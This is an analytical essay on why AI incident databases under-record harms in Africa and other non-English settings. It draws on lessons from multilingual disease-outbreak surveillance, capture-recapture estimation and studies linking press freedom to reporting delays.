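Africa has about 18% of the world's people, but its share of recorded incidents is about one fourteenth of that in AIM and less than a quarter of that in the AIID. These gaps don't measure under-reporting alone, because how likely incidents are to be reported is only one of three things that affect a count. Another is exposure, and population is a poor guide to it, since a continent where fewer people use AI should have fewer AI incidents.

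American over-recording looks much smaller when measured against ChatGPT use instead of population. Mengesha and colleagues use an estimate that about 18% of ChatGPT's users are in the United States. The American share of AIAAIC entries was 11 times the country's share of world population, but only 2.6 times its share of ChatGPT users. The 2.6 figure is not a good estimate of over-recording either, because many AIAAIC entries concern other technologies, such as cars, face recognition or social media. Still, much of what looks like over-recording relative to population could reflect heavier use of AI.

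There seems to be no reliable figure for Africa's share of the world's AI use, so the next table uses several invented ones. Each result is Africa's share of recorded incidents divided by its assumed share of AI use.

| Assumed African share of AI use | AIM (1.3%) | AIID (4.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| 3% | 0.43 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| 18% (same as population) | 0.07 | 0.23 |

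Africa's share of incidents in the AIID suggests under-recording only if Africans account for more than 4.2% of AI use, and its share in AIM only if they account for more than 1.3%. If they accounted for 3%, the AIID would hold more African incidents than expected from use, while AIM would hold fewer than half the expected number. These comparisons assume that using AI is equally risky everywhere. If models are less safe in many African languages, as Iradukunda argues, harm per use may be higher in parts of Africa. If harm per use in Africa were twice the world average and Africans accounted for 5% of use, Africa's share of AIID incidents would be 0.84 times its share of use, which would imply that African incidents had about 42% of the average chance of being recorded.

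People can also be harmed by AI they don't use, so use is a poor measure of exposure to many of these incidents. Someone who has never opened a chatbot can lose money to a cloned voice on the telephone, and Iradukunda points out that products deployed elsewhere can cause harm in Africa. Exposure to deepfakes and scams, which make up most of the African entries, depends more on how many people have phones and social media accounts. Relative to its population, Africa is probably less far behind the rest of the world in these than in chatbot use. The case for serious under-recording is therefore stronger than it looks from the use figures alone, but it rests on an argument about exposure, which nobody has measured.

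### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues have developed a method to separate exposure from harm. An analyst first writes a narrow question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two successive periods and compares how fast each has grown. If exposure is growing, for example, Mengesha and colleagues call the trend "escalating" when harm per exposure also rises and "mitigating" when it falls.

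The estimates come in four grades. The best are direct measurements, such as official filings of vehicle crashes. Next come estimates that combine several partial sources, then ranges from experts. In the fourth grade, the analyst gives no estimate because the experts cannot agree or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Incident databases mainly provide a lower bound, since true harm cannot be less than the harm already recorded.

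Their main example concerns American users who seek support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. Using OpenAI's published figures, user surveys and web traffic, they put the number of such conversations at about 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimate that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. These harmful conversations grew 1.7-fold while the total tripled, so their share fell from 60% to about 33%. When the researchers varied the four estimates within plausible ranges, 58.6% of simulations came out as "mitigating", 9.8% as "escalating" and the rest as unclear.

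Matching AIM entries rose from 8 to 77 even though the chatbots were apparently becoming safer per conversation. Four people were harmed in the three individual cases behind the 2025 matches, compared with an estimated 4 million bad conversations. That is about one recorded victim per million bad conversations, in a country with more coverage than almost any other. Most bad replies lead to no injury that a newspaper could report, so few could ever have become AIM entries. Still, this ratio means that the gap in records between Africa and the United States is much smaller than the gap between what happens anywhere and what the databases contain.

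The method works best for comparing a country with itself over time:

ratio of recorded counts = ratio of exposure × ratio of harm per exposure × ratio of reporting propensity

If reporting propensity stays the same from one year to the next, the last term is 1 and drops out. Even that assumption is strong. The OECD working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* finds that some themes take up a growing share of AIM's coverage while others fade or come and go, and changes in journalists' interest could partly explain this. In a comparison between Nigeria and the United States, the last term is the quantity of interest, so an analyst would have to estimate harm and exposure in each country independently of the databases. For the self-harm question in Nigeria, the analyst would need the number of Nigerian users and the rate of bad replies in Hausa, Yoruba and Nigerian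 English.

The method would probably leave many African entries unclassified. Mengesha and colleagues tried it on deepfake scams and cyberattacks and could classify neither. Attackers don't disclose how often they try, and failed attempts go unreported, so nobody knows how many attacks people are exposed to. Voice-clone fraud could be classified only by using the whole population at risk as the denominator, which reveals little about how many people scammers called.

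### Estimating what both databases missed

Epidemiologists have another way of estimating incomplete counts, called capture-recapture, which uses the overlap between two lists. Suppose that one database holds 100 incidents from a country, a second holds 80, and 40 appear in both. The second database has found 40% of the incidents in the first. If the two work independently, it should also have found about 40% of all the incidents in the country, and since it holds 80, the total must be about 200. In general,

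N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two lists, m is the number of incidents on both and N is the estimated total. Together the databases hold 140 different incidents (100 + 80 − 40), so about 60 are missing from both.

The method's weak point is its assumption that the two databases find incidents independently. Mengesha and colleagues think AIM and the AIID probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. Both are likely to pick up a story in a large newspaper and miss one in a small local paper. Shared sources increase the overlap between the databases, which lowers the estimate. If the true total is still 200 but 60 incidents appear on both lists instead of 40, the formula gives 133. An analyst would conclude that 13 incidents were missing from both databases, when the real number was 80.

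Even if the databases choose independently among the stories available to them, capture-recapture with AIM and the AIID would at best estimate how many incidents the press had reported. If newspapers covered 200 incidents in the country and missed another 800, the formula would still give 200, because both databases draw only on the covered incidents. Estimating the rest requires a list that doesn't come from news coverage, such as complaints to a consumer agency or a bank regulator. India's planned national database could become such a list if companies report to it directly.

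Errors in the lists can instead raise the estimate. If AIM's 100 incidents appear as 150 entries because of duplicates, the estimate rises from 200 to 300. If an analyst misses 10 of the 40 matches, perhaps because the two databases spell a Tigrinya name differently, it rises to 267. Estimates are also less reliable for the countries of most interest because their numbers are small. With lists of 10 and 8 incidents and 4 matches, the estimate is 20, but one match more or fewer would change it to 16 or 27. Another practical obstacle is that AIM limits each download to 100 results. Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of AI incidents for any country. One for South Korea or Türkiye would be a useful start, as long as readers treated it as an estimate of news coverage, and probably a low one.

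### What newspapers in six countries cover

Both databases depend on the press, so it matters whether journalists in different countries write about the same risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The researchers used GPT-4o to select articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that described negative effects of AI. This left 12,385 articles, about 64% of them American. GPT-4o then sorted the effects into seven categories of risk, and its labels closely matched the researchers' on a test sample of 300.

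The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that mention a category. One article can count towards several.

| Country | Economy, society and environment | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
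| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

The differences between countries were statistically significant in every category except privacy and security. Of the six countries' outlets, South Africa's wrote the most about inequality, jobs and the environment, and India's wrote the least about discrimination. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the history of apartheid may have made South African journalists more alert to discrimination. Articles in all six countries rarely mentioned people relying too much on AI or losing control over their own decisions (8.3% on average), so these harms may be under-recorded in each country.

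The largest contrast in the table, between South Africa and Israel on economic and environmental risks, is less than twofold, whereas India's and the United States' shares of the AIAAIC database differed more than 80-fold per head. Editors' preferences among AI topics therefore explain little of the gap in totals, although they could well affect which harms a country's record contains. This is hard to judge from articles alone. For example, Indian newspapers might write less about discrimination by AI because there is less of it, because it is harder to detect, or because editors prefer other stories.

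The sample is also of little use for comparing languages, because Allaham and colleagues collected only articles in English. It leaves out India's Hindi and Tamil papers, Israel's Hebrew press and everything in Zulu or Afrikaans. Paywalls and missing pages reduced it further, to 17.5% of the articles on the researchers' filtered list. The researchers also took their search terms from the New York Times and the AIID, so a South African or Indian story about an AI failure with no American counterpart may have been harder to find.

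## What adding languages did for disease surveillance and could do for AI

Several disease surveillance systems started mainly in English and added other languages later, which offers some evidence on whether reading more languages finds more events. BioCaster, a Japanese system that began scanning online news for outbreaks in 2006, found nothing about a large dengue epidemic in the Brazilian state of Ceará between about July and September 2008, and nothing about the influenza pandemic in Mexico until 21 April 2009. Collier (2010), in *What's unusual in online disease outbreak news?*, suggests that the first miss may be due to BioCaster's lack of Portuguese, and attributes the second to its lack of Spanish. BioCaster has since added both languages.

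Collier's Brazilian case is an anecdote, and his measurements are harder to interpret. He compared BioCaster's alerts on 18 outbreaks with ProMED's postings. With the alert method that worked best overall, BioCaster anticipated only 24% of the postings on dengue in Brazil, its lowest score. But it anticipated all three postings on influenza in Bangladesh, where most people speak Bengali. The Brazilian score may be low partly because ProMED sometimes posted summaries of dengue outbreaks that had begun weeks or months earlier.

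Language was also only part of the problem with SARS. On 27 November 2002, GPHIN picked up Chinese-language reports of a flu-like illness, but nobody translated them, according to *Potential Maternal and Infant Outcomes from Coronavirus 2019-nCoV (SARS-CoV-2) Infecting Pregnant Women*, a review that covers earlier coronavirus outbreaks. China did not report the disease to the WHO until February 2003. Yet in *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS*, Heymann and Rodier (2004) write that the WHO, where both worked, asked China on 5 and 11 December about the reports. China replied that 22 of 23 virus samples were influenza B and that case numbers were normal for the season. Guangdong province probably had influenza and SARS at the same time. A full translation might have helped the WHO tell them apart, but the WHO had already heard about the illness and asked the government to explain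 it.

### How the health systems added languages

GPHIN worked in English and French from 1997 and relaunched as a multilingual system in November 2004, after SARS. By 2010 it worked in nine languages, according to Hartley and colleagues: Arabic, English, Farsi, French, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, and simplified and traditional Chinese, which they count separately. Keller and colleagues explain that software translates non-English articles into English and English ones into the other languages, and analysts then edit the output until the gist is clear. The WHO's review of the older, mostly English system included outbreaks in 132 countries, so even that version had a wide reach. Nobody seems to have published a comparable review of the multilingual version.

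HealthMap covered English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese and French by 2009. *Surveillance for Neisseria meningitidis Disease Activity and Transmission Using Information Technology* (Ahmed, Oviedo-Orta and colleagues, 2015) lists those five plus Portuguese and Arabic as its core languages. HealthMap had more recently added German, Korean, Japanese, Vietnamese, Malay and Indonesian, and it processed Italian and Thai for particular projects. PADI-web, a French system that has monitored news of animal diseases since 2016, expanded to seven languages in 2020 and sixteen by 2021. GPHIN and HealthMap both began with languages that are official in many countries. Neither system's list includes Hausa, Swahili, Bengali or Hindi.

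A system can support a language and still collect few reports from a country where people speak it. Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge (2022) studied influenza reports from 24 countries between 2013 and 2019 in *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection*. They note that HealthMap, which had few reports from 12 of the countries, did not filter for news in those countries' official languages. But those 12 countries include Nigeria and South Africa, where English is official, and Costa Rica, Ecuador and Uruguay, where people speak Spanish. HealthMap had supported both languages for years, so perhaps its operators had to set up the filters country by country. Ganser and colleagues also found no sign that HealthMap detected epidemics better in countries with English as an official language.

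### What the extra languages found

The best measurement of what adding languages does comes from a second BioCaster study, *Towards cross-lingual alerting for bursty epidemic events* (Collier, 2011). Collier tracked 16 outbreaks from January to May 2010, once with English news alone and once with news in 13 languages, which Google's software translated into English. An alarm counted as correct if it came on the day of a ProMED alert or up to seven days before. Collier tested five alarm rules, and the table shows two of them. C3 flags days with far more stories than a recent baseline, and the F-statistic flags a jump in how much the daily counts vary.

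| | C3, English | C3, 13 languages | F-statistic, English | F-statistic, 13 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProMED alerts anticipated | 52% | 67% | 67% | 87% |
| Alarms that were correct | 54% | 48% | 45% | 45% |
| Alarms per 100 days | 7.6 | 12.0 | 16.2 | 26.6 |
| Average lead over ProMED (days) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.3 |

With C3, the extra languages helped BioCaster anticipate about 23 more of ProMED's 153 alerts, but they also made more work by raising about 90 more alarms. Some of the alarms counted as false were real. On 6 March, for example, BioCaster found the Spanish version of an Angolan news agency's report on eight cholera deaths. ProMED cited the same report on 19 March, so BioCaster's find was too early to count as correct.

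More news could also hide an outbreak. A few days later, a burst of Spanish stories about a cholera prevention campaign in Luanda, Angola's capital, raised the baseline so much that real warning signs on 14 and 16 March set off no alarm. BioCaster did better on this outbreak with English alone.

The new languages also did not spread coverage more evenly. About 80% of the news concerned half of the outbreaks, whether BioCaster used English alone or all 13 languages. Collier concludes that the added languages may have deepened coverage more than they broadened it. Dengue in Brazil and Bolivia and foot-and-mouth disease in China were exceptions. In Brazil and China, the local press wrote a great deal about the outbreaks, and the English-language press wrote much less.

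The gains from adding languages may also shrink after the first few. In *Factors Influencing Performance of Internet-Based Biosurveillance Systems Used in Epidemic Intelligence*, Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues (2014) searched six systems for 86 outbreaks that a French public health institute had verified in 2010. English accounted for 53% of the first reports they found, and English, Spanish, French, Russian, Portuguese, Arabic and Chinese together accounted for 97%. Having human analysts evidently mattered much more than having dozens of languages. Among the automated systems, MedISys, with 60 languages, found 56% of the outbreaks without borrowing from another system, while HealthMap, with seven, found 58%. Among those with analysts, Argus found 91% with 50 languages and ProMED found 92% with seven.

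Smaller languages may still be useful despite this result. The French institute relied on such systems to learn of outbreaks, so an outbreak reported only in a Hausa newspaper would probably have been missing from its list. Barboza and colleagues add that their searchers may have found it easier to spot reports in English, French, Spanish or Portuguese. The result also concerns diseases serious enough to interest a foreign government, whereas many local AI failures would not interest one.

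One newer study reports a large gain from a language outside the usual seven, but its design is weak. EPIWATCH, an Australian system, searched in 45 languages but relied on English, French and Arabic for Nigeria. In *Early Detection and Surveillance of Infectious Disease Outbreaks in Nigeria*, Kolawole, Quigley and colleagues (2026) added 115 search terms in Nigerian Pidgin, which more than 75 million people use. EPIWATCH then produced 112 Nigerian outbreak reports in March 2024. Kolawole and colleagues compare this with a median of 27 for earlier Marches, a rise of 315%. But the paper's own March totals for 2018 to 2023, without 2020, are 9, 6, 42, 96 and 72. Their median is 42, and the 2022 total was already close to that of 2024. The paper also doesn't count reports from Pidgin articles separately. Kolawole and colleagues acknowledge the limits of a one-month comparison and suggest a better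 test, searching the same old news with and without the Pidgin terms.

### Do English-speaking countries get more coverage?

Rodde, Hammami and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Modelling the drivers of outbreak communication in online media news*, using PADI-web's data on avian influenza and African swine fever, a pig disease that does not infect people. They used English-language articles from July 2018 to June 2019 and kept only outbreaks they could match to an official notification to the World Organisation for Animal Health.

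For each disease, the researchers built a network linking outbreaks to the sources that had supplied news of them. A source was anyone an article cited for information, such as Reuters or a veterinary authority. The researchers then fitted an exponential random graph model, which estimates how each characteristic of a source or outbreak changes the odds of a link, while accounting for the dependence between links.

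| | Avian influenza | African swine fever |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks | 199 | 277 |
| Sources | 212 | 204 |
| Links | 969 | 1,340 |
| Outbreaks where English is an official language | 51 | 4 |
| Odds ratio for English as an official language | 1.76 | not in final model |
| In the news before official notification | 52 (26%) | 99 (36%) |

For avian influenza, the odds that a given source supplied news of an outbreak were 1.76 times as high if the outbreak was in a country with English as an official language. Only about 2.3% of possible source-outbreak pairs were linked in this way, so for a typical pair this would raise the chance of a link from 2.3% to roughly 4%. A few heavily covered countries may account for much of the effect. Three outbreaks in India had 36, 22 and 20 links, compared with an average of about five.

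Language made no detectable difference for swine fever, but only four outbreaks were in countries where English is official, which left very little data for comparison. China alone had 120 of the 277 outbreaks. English-language articles got news of the outbreaks largely from organisations that routinely pass it on. The most frequently cited sources were Reuters, China's veterinary authority and the Xinhua news agency. News agencies can report AI incidents too, but in most countries no authority is responsible for announcing them.

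Region mattered more than language. The odds of a link were 9.95 times as high for avian influenza outbreaks in the Americas as for those in Africa, 2.89 times as high in South-East Asia and 2.57 times as high in Europe. The model controlled for official language, so these gaps have other causes. Rodde and colleagues suggest that African countries may be less able to detect and report outbreaks, that their media have fewer resources, and that human diseases such as cholera may crowd out news about avian influenza. Sources everywhere also tended to report on their own region.

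The study probably understates the language gap, because it included an outbreak in its network only if at least one English-language article described it. If only Bulgarian newspapers covered a sick flock, the outbreak wasn't in the data. The odds ratio of 1.76 therefore measures how much attention outbreaks got once the English-language press had noticed them, not how many outbreaks that press missed. Likewise, the 26% and 36% that appeared in the news before official notification are shares of the outbreaks in the network, not of all outbreaks.

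### What local newspapers added

Many newspapers exist only on paper, so they never reach a system like HealthMap, whatever their language. For *Evaluation of Local Media Surveillance for Improved Disease Recognition and Monitoring* (2014), Schwind, Wolking and colleagues asked local teams in five countries at high risk of new diseases to read a few newspapers each week for 16 weeks in 2012 and 2013. The teams were to choose papers that did not already feed into HealthMap or Google News. They then checked whether HealthMap had the same events within a month.

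| Country | Events in local papers | Of these, missing from HealthMap | Events only in HealthMap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 28 | 21 | 20 |
| Bolivia | 24 | 15 | 97 |
| Cameroon | 29 | 29 | 7 |
| Tanzania | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Uganda | 0 | 0 | 106 |
| Total | 87 | 71 | 236 |

HealthMap had missed 71 of the 87 events, or 82%. The events found in Tanzania, all from Swahili newspapers, included suspected Ebola and cholera. Readers spent only about two hours a week on average, and the newspapers in Tanzania cost only $62.33 for the whole trial.

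But the 82% overstates what HealthMap missed. More than half of the 87 events were "risk events", such as wildlife poaching or a bat infestation, which HealthMap isn't designed to collect. In Cameroon, these made up 25 of the 29. Nobody verified the stories. Local papers also couldn't replace HealthMap, which found 236 events that the readers did not. The Ugandan team read papers in Luganda and Runyakitara and found nothing, while HealthMap collected 106 reports, mainly on Ebola, Marburg virus and measles. Schwind and colleagues suspect that the team had picked papers unlikely to cover health.

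The capture-recapture formula gives a rough estimate of how many events both methods missed. HealthMap had 27 Bangladeshi events and the local papers had 28, with seven on both lists, which implies about 108 in total (27 × 28 / 7). Without the six risk events, the estimate falls to about 85, if none of them was among the seven matches. Either way, the two lists together held only about half of the events that some newspaper or website had probably reported.

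It is hard to say how much of the gap in these countries was due to language. Four of the five Cameroonian papers were in French, which HealthMap could already process, yet it had none of their stories. Schwind and colleagues attribute this to the lack of digital editions. Translation software would not have helped with those papers, but having a person scan the printed copies did.

Bangladesh has used a similar method nationally. Its disease control institute paid a company to compile daily reports from Bengali and English newspapers, and found outbreaks that officials might not otherwise have investigated. But according to *Low-Cost National Media-Based Surveillance System for Public Health Events, Bangladesh*, the system covered only papers sold in Dhaka, so it missed some that circulated only locally.

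People with local knowledge also helped at the start of COVID-19. ProMED, which relies on local experts, reported the outbreak from a Chinese online source on 30 December 2019. PADI-web and HealthMap found their first stories a day later, when the Wuhan authorities announced it, according to *Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases*. HealthMap had already been able to process Chinese for about ten years. A one-day lead in one outbreak is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the advantage that Barboza and colleagues found for systems with human analysts.

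### Accepting a language and reading it

The AIID has accepted reports in languages other than English since August 2022. Before then, all its reports were in English (McGregor and Varela, 2022, *Multilingual Incident Reporting*). The new system tagged each report with its original language and machine-translated it into every language the website displayed. The database accepted reports in 133 languages, including Hausa, Lao and Tigrinya, but at first displayed only English and Spanish, with French to follow.

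McGregor and Varela limited the display because they did not trust machine translation for the languages it handled worst. They found even translations between Spanish and English "interpretable, but awkward and inconsistent", though good enough for discovering incidents. They planned to label machine translations, link to the originals and let readers correct mistakes. As a warning, they describe how Google's camera app turned the title of a book by South Korea's first culture minister into an obscenity.

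Richards and colleagues found that, two and a half years later, the AIID's reports still came almost exclusively from English-language media. HealthMap and BioCaster fetch articles themselves, so adding a language brings in new material at once. The AIID relies on contributors to find articles, so accepting Lao articles achieves little if no contributor reads the Lao press.

Language models make this easier to change. BioCaster's English software alone used more than 2,800 hand-written templates to pick out events, and its 13-language version had to translate everything into English first. A current model can read an article in the original language, judge whether it describes an AI incident and write an English summary. AIM already uses models for the last two steps. Cost need not be a serious obstacle. If an article averages 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and a model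 costs 10 cents per million tokens, reading a million articles a day would cost $100 a day. Even at ten times that price, it would cost far less than paying people to read as much.

Experience in disease surveillance suggests starting with Spanish, French, Russian, Portuguese, Arabic and Chinese, where a database doesn't already cover them. It also suggests that checking stories will take more work than translating them. If adding languages increases the number of doubtful AI stories as it increased BioCaster's alarms, the AIID's editors will have more to review, and AIM, which doesn't have editors check each entry, will have more errors in its totals. There could also be more duplicates. The Angolan agency published its cholera stories in four languages, and an AI incident reported in the same way could become four entries unless the software recognises them as one.

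### What translation cannot supply

Translation systems cannot find the many African incidents that, according to Iradukunda, nobody wrote about. They also cannot reach outlets that no aggregator carries, which include print-only newspapers and much of radio and television. Schwind and colleagues left out broadcasts because transcripts were hard to get, although several participants thought that radio and television were the main source of local health news. Speech recognition could now produce many of those transcripts, but somebody would still have to record the stations, and the software may work poorly in the languages where it is needed most.

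Vocabulary is a less obvious obstacle. Diseases have names, and BioCaster could map "swine flu", "pig flu" and "Mexican influenza" to a single term. Even so, Kolawole and colleagues needed a native speaker to write the Pidgin search terms, which they checked against BBC Pidgin articles and Nigerian social media. AI failures have no fixed names. A villager who loses food aid may tell a reporter that "the computer" or "the new system" removed her. Even a perfect English translation of the story would not mention AI. AIM relies on Event Registry's AI tags, so it could miss the story, just as it could miss an article written in English that blamed "the computer". Searching for the harm instead, such as wrongly stopped benefits, would find more of these stories, but also many in which no AI was involved.

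A trial like that of Schwind and colleagues could measure these losses for AI. Readers in a few countries would spend two hours a week on local papers and broadcasts and note every case where an automated system appeared to have harmed someone, whatever the reporter called it. Researchers would then determine which cases involved AI and look for them in AIM and the AIID. For each missing case, they could check whether the story was online, appeared in Event Registry and used a recognisable term for AI. These checks would show how many missing cases better translation could have recovered.

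## Whether a free press and internet access bring reports out sooner

Translation software helps only with stories that somebody has published, so coverage also depends on how easily news of a harm gets out. In *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*, McAlarnen, Smith and colleagues (2014) studied 318 disease outbreaks between 1996 and 2009. Outbreaks became public sooner in countries with freer presses and more internet users. The expected delay was more than a month in a country with no internet users and one day in a country with 75 users per 100 people.

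### Reporting lags in 318 outbreaks

McAlarnen and colleagues started with 398 outbreaks. They dropped 52 with no diagnosed pathogen, 27 for which they lacked country data, and one on Réunion, because French national statistics describe the island poorly. For the rest, they used the reporting lag, the number of days between the first record of an outbreak and the first public report of it.

The researchers tested five possible predictors: press freedom, internet users per 100 people, mobile phone subscriptions per 100 people, health spending per person, and whether the pathogen infects only humans. The press freedom scores came from the American organisation Freedom House and ran from 0 (most free) to 100 (least free).

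The model assumes that an outbreak nobody has yet reported has the same chance p of becoming public on each day. The chance of a lag of exactly y days is then

Pr(Y = y) = p(1 − p)^y

and the average lag is (1 − p)/p. The value of p depends on the country through a logistic formula, ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, where each x is one of the predictors. Since p/(1 − p) is 1 divided by the average lag, this amounts to

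expected lag = e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Each extra internet user per 100 people therefore shortens the expected lag by a fixed percentage, which is about 4.5% if the lag falls from 31 days to 1 as users rise from 0 to 75. Going from 0 to 10 users cuts the lag by about 11 days, compared with about half a day for going from 65 to 75. On this model, nearly all the benefit of internet access comes in countries where few people have it.

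China's expected lag was 13.3 days in 2003 and 5.7 days in 2009. The daily chance of a report is p = 1/(1 + expected lag), so it rose from about 7% to 15%. The chance of a report within seven days, 1 − (1 − p)^7, rose from about 40% to 68%.

However, these are the model's predictions for China, not observed delays. McAlarnen and colleagues suggest that scrutiny after SARS and the new International Health Regulations may have helped. But the model has no variable for either, so its prediction could have changed only because China's scores on the predictors changed, and internet use was growing fast.

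The researchers compared combinations of predictors using Akaike's information criterion (AIC), a score that falls as a model fits the data better and rises with each extra variable. They treated a difference of more than 8 as strong evidence for the lower-scoring model and one between 2 and 8 as weak evidence.

| Predictors in the model | AIC above the best model |
|---|---|
| Press freedom, internet, health spending, phones | 0 |
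| Press freedom, internet, health spending | 3.0 |
| Press freedom, internet | 7.3 |
| Internet, phones (best without press freedom) | 10.6 |
| Press freedom (best without internet) | 15.7 |
| None | 26.0 |

Removing either press freedom or internet use makes the model clearly worse, regardless of which other variables it includes, so each predicts something the other does not. The evidence for health spending and phones is weak by the researchers' own criterion.

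### What else could explain it

These findings are correlations. Countries with free presses also tend to be richer and more democratic, with better laboratories and more doctors. Health spending partly captures these differences, and reassuringly, press freedom remained a useful predictor when the model included it. But the model has no measure of democracy or of how well a country's surveillance works.

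Unexpectedly, lags were slightly longer in countries with more phones and higher health spending, the two weaker predictors. McAlarnen and colleagues attribute this to phone coverage in outbreak-prone countries such as Vietnam, Mexico and China, and to outbreaks in rich countries, including legionellosis in Norway and West Nile virus in the United States. It could also be a statistical artefact, because phones, internet use and health spending tend to rise together, and a regression on such variables can easily overestimate the effect of one and give another the wrong sign. If so, the estimated effect of internet use may be too large.

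A bigger worry is that the model doesn't include the year, so the estimated effect of internet use may include the effects of other improvements. Internet use rose almost everywhere between 1996 and 2009, while ProMED and GPHIN grew and governments reacted to SARS. *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* (Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues, 2012) studied outbreaks from the same list of 398 and found that lags were about 29% shorter after SARS than before, adjusting for region and for who reported first.

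The predicted number of days also shouldn't be taken literally, although the direction of the effect is more believable. The model gives the Democratic Republic of the Congo an expected lag of 12.0 days in 2007 and 17.6 in 2008, although very few Congolese were online. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a lag of over a month in countries without internet users, unless the other predictors account for the difference. They are also well below the median of 43 days that *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) reports for African outbreaks.

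### What other outbreak studies found

Kluberg and colleagues extended the same kind of data to 2014. They had too few outbreaks to test internet use, and nobody seems to have repeated that analysis since. They did compare countries by level of democracy, which is related to press freedom but not the same. The last column below subtracts one median from the other, so it only roughly shows how long an outbreak stayed out of public view after it was discovered.

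| Level of democracy | Median days to discovery | Median days to public report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 17 | 23 | 6 |
| Second quarter | 23.5 | 32 | 8.5 |
| Third quarter | 35 | 47 | 12 |
| Lowest quarter | 10 | 32.5 | 22.5 |

Kluberg and colleagues saw no noteworthy trend here, and there is none in the total delay. The least democratic countries disclosed outbreaks about as quickly as those in the second quartile. But they discovered outbreaks fastest and then apparently took the longest to disclose them, which is the stage where a controlled press should matter most. The pattern may partly reflect which diseases broke out where, since discovery was quickest in the Western Pacific, the WHO region that includes China and Vietnam.

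It is less clear that journalists and other unofficial sources report outbreaks sooner than governments do. Mondor and colleagues found a median lag of 23 days for outbreaks that unofficial sources reported first and 33 days for those that governments reported first. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it almost vanished after adjustment for region and period. Governments reported 61% of the outbreaks first.

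Tsai, Tseng and colleagues (2013), in *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks*, matched 322 WHO reports on influenza with ProMED's reports of the same events. ProMED reported them about four days earlier on average. The odds that the two reports were more than three days apart were about ten times as high in countries with strong civil liberties as in unfree ones, though the plausible range is from under 2 to 65 times.

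The gap between two reports of an outbreak doesn't measure how long after the outbreak began either one appeared. Suppose local papers in a free country report an outbreak on day 5 and the WHO reports it on day 12. The gap is seven days. If nobody in an unfree country publishes anything until day 20, and then everybody does, the gap is zero, but the public learns of the outbreak 15 days later than in the free country. Tsai and colleagues suggest something similar, that free media report outbreaks before slow official channels do.

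The study by Ganser and colleagues of seasonal influenza in 24 countries is harder to dismiss. HealthMap detected about 3 percentage points more of the epidemics in countries whose press was 10 points less free on a 100-point index, and the WHO's EIOS detected about 5 points more, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. Press freedom also had no significant correlation with the number of news reports. Influenza comes every winter and doesn't embarrass governments, so they have little reason to censor reports of it, and Ganser and colleagues doubt that their results apply to rarer and more newsworthy diseases. Still, the study suggests that a free press may not help with every kind of event. The PADI-web study of animal diseases also kept press freedom in its models.

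### Harms that nobody ever reports

The McAlarnen data include only outbreaks that eventually became public, because the original list came from the WHO's outbreak news. Suppose an unfree country has 100 outbreaks, reports 50 after an average of two weeks, and permanently hides the other 50. The data would show an average lag of two weeks. If unfree countries hide more outbreaks than free ones, the study understates the effect of press freedom.

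In *Infectious Disease Underreporting Is Predicted by Country-Level Preparedness, Politics, and Pathogen Severity*, Meadows, Oppenheim and colleagues (2022) avoided some of this by collecting studies that had independently estimated the true number of cases, for example from blood surveys or capture-recapture. They used 112 such estimates to examine what predicted the share of true cases that appeared in official counts.

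Media bias was linked to whether a country's cases were reported, even after accounting for the country's epidemic preparedness and how deadly the disease was. Bias was scored from 0, where the media ignore the opposition, to 4, where coverage is balanced. Each one-point increase was associated with 57% higher odds that a case was reported. For a country that reports 20% of its cases, a one-point increase would raise that to about 28%.

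This is the best evidence that the media environment is connected with whether harms get counted, as well as how soon. But more than half of the estimates the researchers collected came from the best-prepared countries, so there is less evidence about the countries of most interest. It also concerns cases in official statistics, which journalists don't compile, so biased media may simply be a sign of a government that also pressures its health ministry.

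COVID-19 reporting followed a similar pattern. *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* found that countries with freer media recorded fewer cases but more deaths, and suggested that they may have counted deaths more truthfully. Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, found that the gap between official COVID-19 deaths and the rise in deaths from all causes was larger in autocracies. If AI incident reporting follows the same pattern, open countries will look more dangerous than closed ones.

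### Nobody has tested this for AI

No published study appears to have tested whether countries with freer presses have more recorded AI incidents, or whether incidents there become public sooner. The nearest is *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), which uses the number of AIID incidents in each country and year to measure how visible AI risk is. It controls for income, urbanisation and high-technology exports, but does not list press freedom as a control.

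Other recent work also can't settle whether a free press and internet access bring reports out sooner. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 incidents involving children but does not record where they happened. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) says the databases overrepresent large English-speaking AI companies, but it covers only firms registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

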